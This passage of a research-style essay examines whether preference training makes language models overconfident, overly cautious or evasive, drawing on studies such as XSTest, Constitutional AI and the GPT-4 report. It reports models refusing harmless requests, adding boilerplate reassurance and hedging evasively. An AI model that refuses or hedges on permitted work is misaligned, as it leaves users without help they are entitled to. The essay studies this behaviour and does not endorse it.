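Reward models also favor high confidence when it is expressed as a number. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, made two copies of each answer and attached a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher number, whether the answer was originally chosen or rejected. Ordinary preference data rarely contain such scores, so the models must have generalized from something else, perhaps labelers' dislike of uncertain wording.

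Leng and colleagues asked language models to rate their own confidence. Models trained with PPO or DPO gave high ratings more often than the same models before preference training. Leng and colleagues also say that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their results on this are mixed. They used expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For Llama3-8B, this error fell after ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons.

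Llama3-8B's calibration error fell after PPO because its accuracy rose. On school math with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy went from 54.8% to 73.9%, and calibration error fell from 43.7 points to 25.7. If a model is overconfident in every confidence bin, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which gives 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after it.

By the same calculation, Llama3-8B's confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, but never by more than 2.3 points. Preference training seems to have raised it, but the fine-tuned model's stated confidence was already very high, so most of its overconfidence came from earlier training.

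Contrastive training does not have to make a model overconfident if the preference pairs penalize misplaced confidence. Leng and colleagues built pairs that favored high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones, then used them to further train a version of Mistral-7B that had already undergone DPO. The model's calibration error on a commonsense test fell from 17.7 points to 5.1. Further DPO on the same answers without the confidence pairs lowered it only to 11.6.

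Preference training can also affect a model's internal probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. They matched closely before post-training and much less closely afterward. Such a mismatch could arise even if no response in the preference data contained a hedge. Suppose a model gives its favored answer a 70% probability and is right 70% of the time. If that answer scores 0.2 points higher than the alternative, the optimum at a beta of 0.1 raises its probability to 95%. The model is then overconfident, because it is still right only 70% of the time.

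### Caveats and canned reassurance

Early evidence of excess caution comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), by the Anthropic team that created HH-RLHF. The team reports that many of its early models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. For example, the models recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all.

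Their explanation is that training went too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. To check this, they compared the reward model's scores for the trained model's responses with its scores for the responses in the preference data. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the trained model's scores were in the upper tail of the harmlessness data. Its helpfulness scores were in the ordinary range.

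Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to testing for overshoot in caution. But it relies on the same score that training was raising, and a flat refusal, a caveat or a thoughtful explanation could all score high on harmlessness. It doesn't show whether the model used more caveats than the chosen responses.

The way Bai and colleagues collected the data may have made exaggeration more likely. They asked crowd workers to pick the *more harmful* of two responses and treated the other as preferred. They point out that models could learn from this data what to avoid, but not what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request would look like. The penalty for diverging from the reference model was also very weak, with a weight of 0.001. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

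Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a similar problem with harmlessness labels from an AI model. Overtrained models became too harsh or added boilerplate, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to hostile prompts.

The paper also describes a change in the labels that reduced the exaggeration. When the labeling model reasoned step by step, it gave probabilities close to 0 or 100%, and models trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more.

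The Bradley-Terry model predicts this because less certain labels imply smaller differences in score. The experiment resembles the one proposed earlier for bold sections, with less consistent labels. It is good evidence that overly certain labels contribute to exaggeration, but the researchers judged the responses by reading them and gave no counts of caveats or boilerplate.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* also says that after RLHF a model may become overly cautious on safe inputs, refusing innocent requests or "excessively hedging". For example, an early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to buy cheap cigarettes. GPT-4 therefore showed signs of both predicted problems, less reliable confidence and too much caution, but the report doesn't measure how often it hedged.

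More recently, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) traces some of this caution to the reward by comparing reward models trained on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. Those trained only on harmlessness data did best overall in the safety tests, but not on tasks where answering was better than refusing. They also beat the helpfulness-trained models on some tests of factual accuracy and precise instruction following, so the harmlessness data taught them more than to prefer refusals.

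### Refusals of harmless requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?" The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters.

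Needless refusals are weaker evidence of overshoot than they may seem. Röttger and colleagues attribute them to oversensitivity to particular words, so that a model trained to refuse questions about killing people also refuses questions about killing time. Similarly, a pigeon trained to peck at one color also pecks at similar colors, but it may still peck most at the original. Training a model to imitate refusals could also make it refuse needlessly. Overshoot would require the model to refuse more often than the chosen responses do on the same kinds of prompts.

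The wording of refusals in the training data also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on different kinds of refusals. Models trained on refusals that gave a reason without explicitly stating the refusal answered more of the harmless requests that looked harmful.

Current models rarely refuse the questions in the older tests of this kind. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, thousands of benign prompts from XSTest and similar collections, and described the classic collections as close to saturated. Each model still refused between 9 and 144 benign or controversial prompts on some attempts but not others. Developers have known about XSTest since 2023 and may have trained against this kind of mistake, so low refusal rates on it do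 not mean that they have solved the problem in general. Jordan separately recorded the requests that providers' filters blocked, and those blocks are not evidence of how preference training changed the model.

### Answers that commit to nothing

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models have also favored vague answers that people mostly rejected. There is some evidence that DPO makes models more evasive too. In *Adversarial DPO* (2024), a study of dialogue models, a measure of evasiveness rose by more than 20% after ordinary DPO, relative to the starting model.

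That paper explains hedging as a compromise. When the data reflect conflicting values, an evasive answer may earn a moderate reward whichever side the labelers take. This could happen with a separate reward model, which scores any response. For DPO, likelihood displacement may explain hedging better. If two committed answers both lose probability, a noncommittal one can gain it, and that would not be overshoot.

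### Guidelines, system prompts and safety policy

Developers' instructions to labelers explain some of the excess caution. Anthropic's crowd workers originally judged only which response was more harmful, and "I can't answer that" is never the more harmful one. According to *Constitutional AI*, this probably produced a lot of data favoring evasion. When Anthropic later told workers to prefer thoughtful responses to evasive ones, they rated models trained on the older data as less harmless late in training, probably because those models were becoming more evasive. This was more evasion than Anthropic now wanted, but the models may only have learned the behavior that the old labels favored.

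OpenAI researchers reached a similar diagnosis. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) warn that without precise instructions to labelers, safety data can make a model overly cautious or judgmental. To prevent this, they write rules, such as that a refusal should not be judgmental, and have a language model grade responses against them during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already used a similar system for GPT-4, rewarding the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. The developer's rules partly determine how cautious such a model is, so its caveats can't be attributed to preference pairs alone.

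System prompts can greatly change how often a model refuses, without any training. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's system prompt, its full refusal rate fell from 38% to 14%. Adding a safety prompt to a Mistral model raised its full refusal rate from 0.8% to 9.6%. More than half of Llama 2's full refusals on this test therefore depended on its system prompt.

Some developers may also accept needless refusals in exchange for safety. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89 between models' safety scores and their rates of needless refusal across 32 systems. One would expect this correlation if safety training often exaggerates caution, but also if some developers deliberately set a stricter threshold than others.

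These explanations account better for caveats and refusals than for missing expressions of doubt. None of the studies describes a developer telling labelers to penalize uncertainty, and the GPT-4 results show poorer calibration in a model whose developer was also worried about excessive hedging.

### Counting hedges in the pairs and the answers

None of these studies compares the amount of hedging in a model's answers with the amount in the chosen responses from its training data on similar prompts, so overshoot in hedging is inferred rather than measured. Zhou and colleagues counted uncertain wording in both chosen and rejected texts. They also found that base models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while models after RLHF did the reverse. But those models were answering exam questions, mostly under instructions to show their reasoning or their level of certainty, so their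 rates can't be compared with those in the preference data.

A direct measurement would start with an open model and the preference pairs its developers used. The researcher would hold out some prompts, have the model answer them with no system prompt, and count hedges in the chosen, rejected and generated responses. Uncertain wording, caveats, noncommittal answers and refusals would need separate counts, because a rise in one could hide a fall in another. The table shows what the theory predicts for uncertain wording and caveats. The rates of uncertain wording in the data come from Zhou and colleagues, and the rates of caveats are invented.

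| | Uncertain wording on factual questions | Caveats on sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected responses | 5.0% | 30% |
| Chosen responses | 4.5% | 40% |
| Perfect imitation of chosen responses | 4.5% | 40% |
| Optimum at a beta of 0.1 | 1.5% | 98% |

Real training would probably stop well short of the last row. Overshoot is also harder to detect for uncertain wording, because such wording starts out rare and its frequency can't fall below zero. About 500 answers from each source would usually be enough to tell 1.5% from 4.5%, but detecting a smaller change would take many more.

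The researcher would also have to allow for changes in length and accuracy. Preference training often makes answers longer, which leaves more room for caveats, so it would help to report caveats per hundred words as well as the share of answers that contain any. A model that has become more accurate has less reason to express doubt, so the researcher should count uncertain wording separately in right and wrong answers. Repeating the measurements on a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses, and on one trained with the labels swapped, would show whether the contrast between paired responses caused the change.
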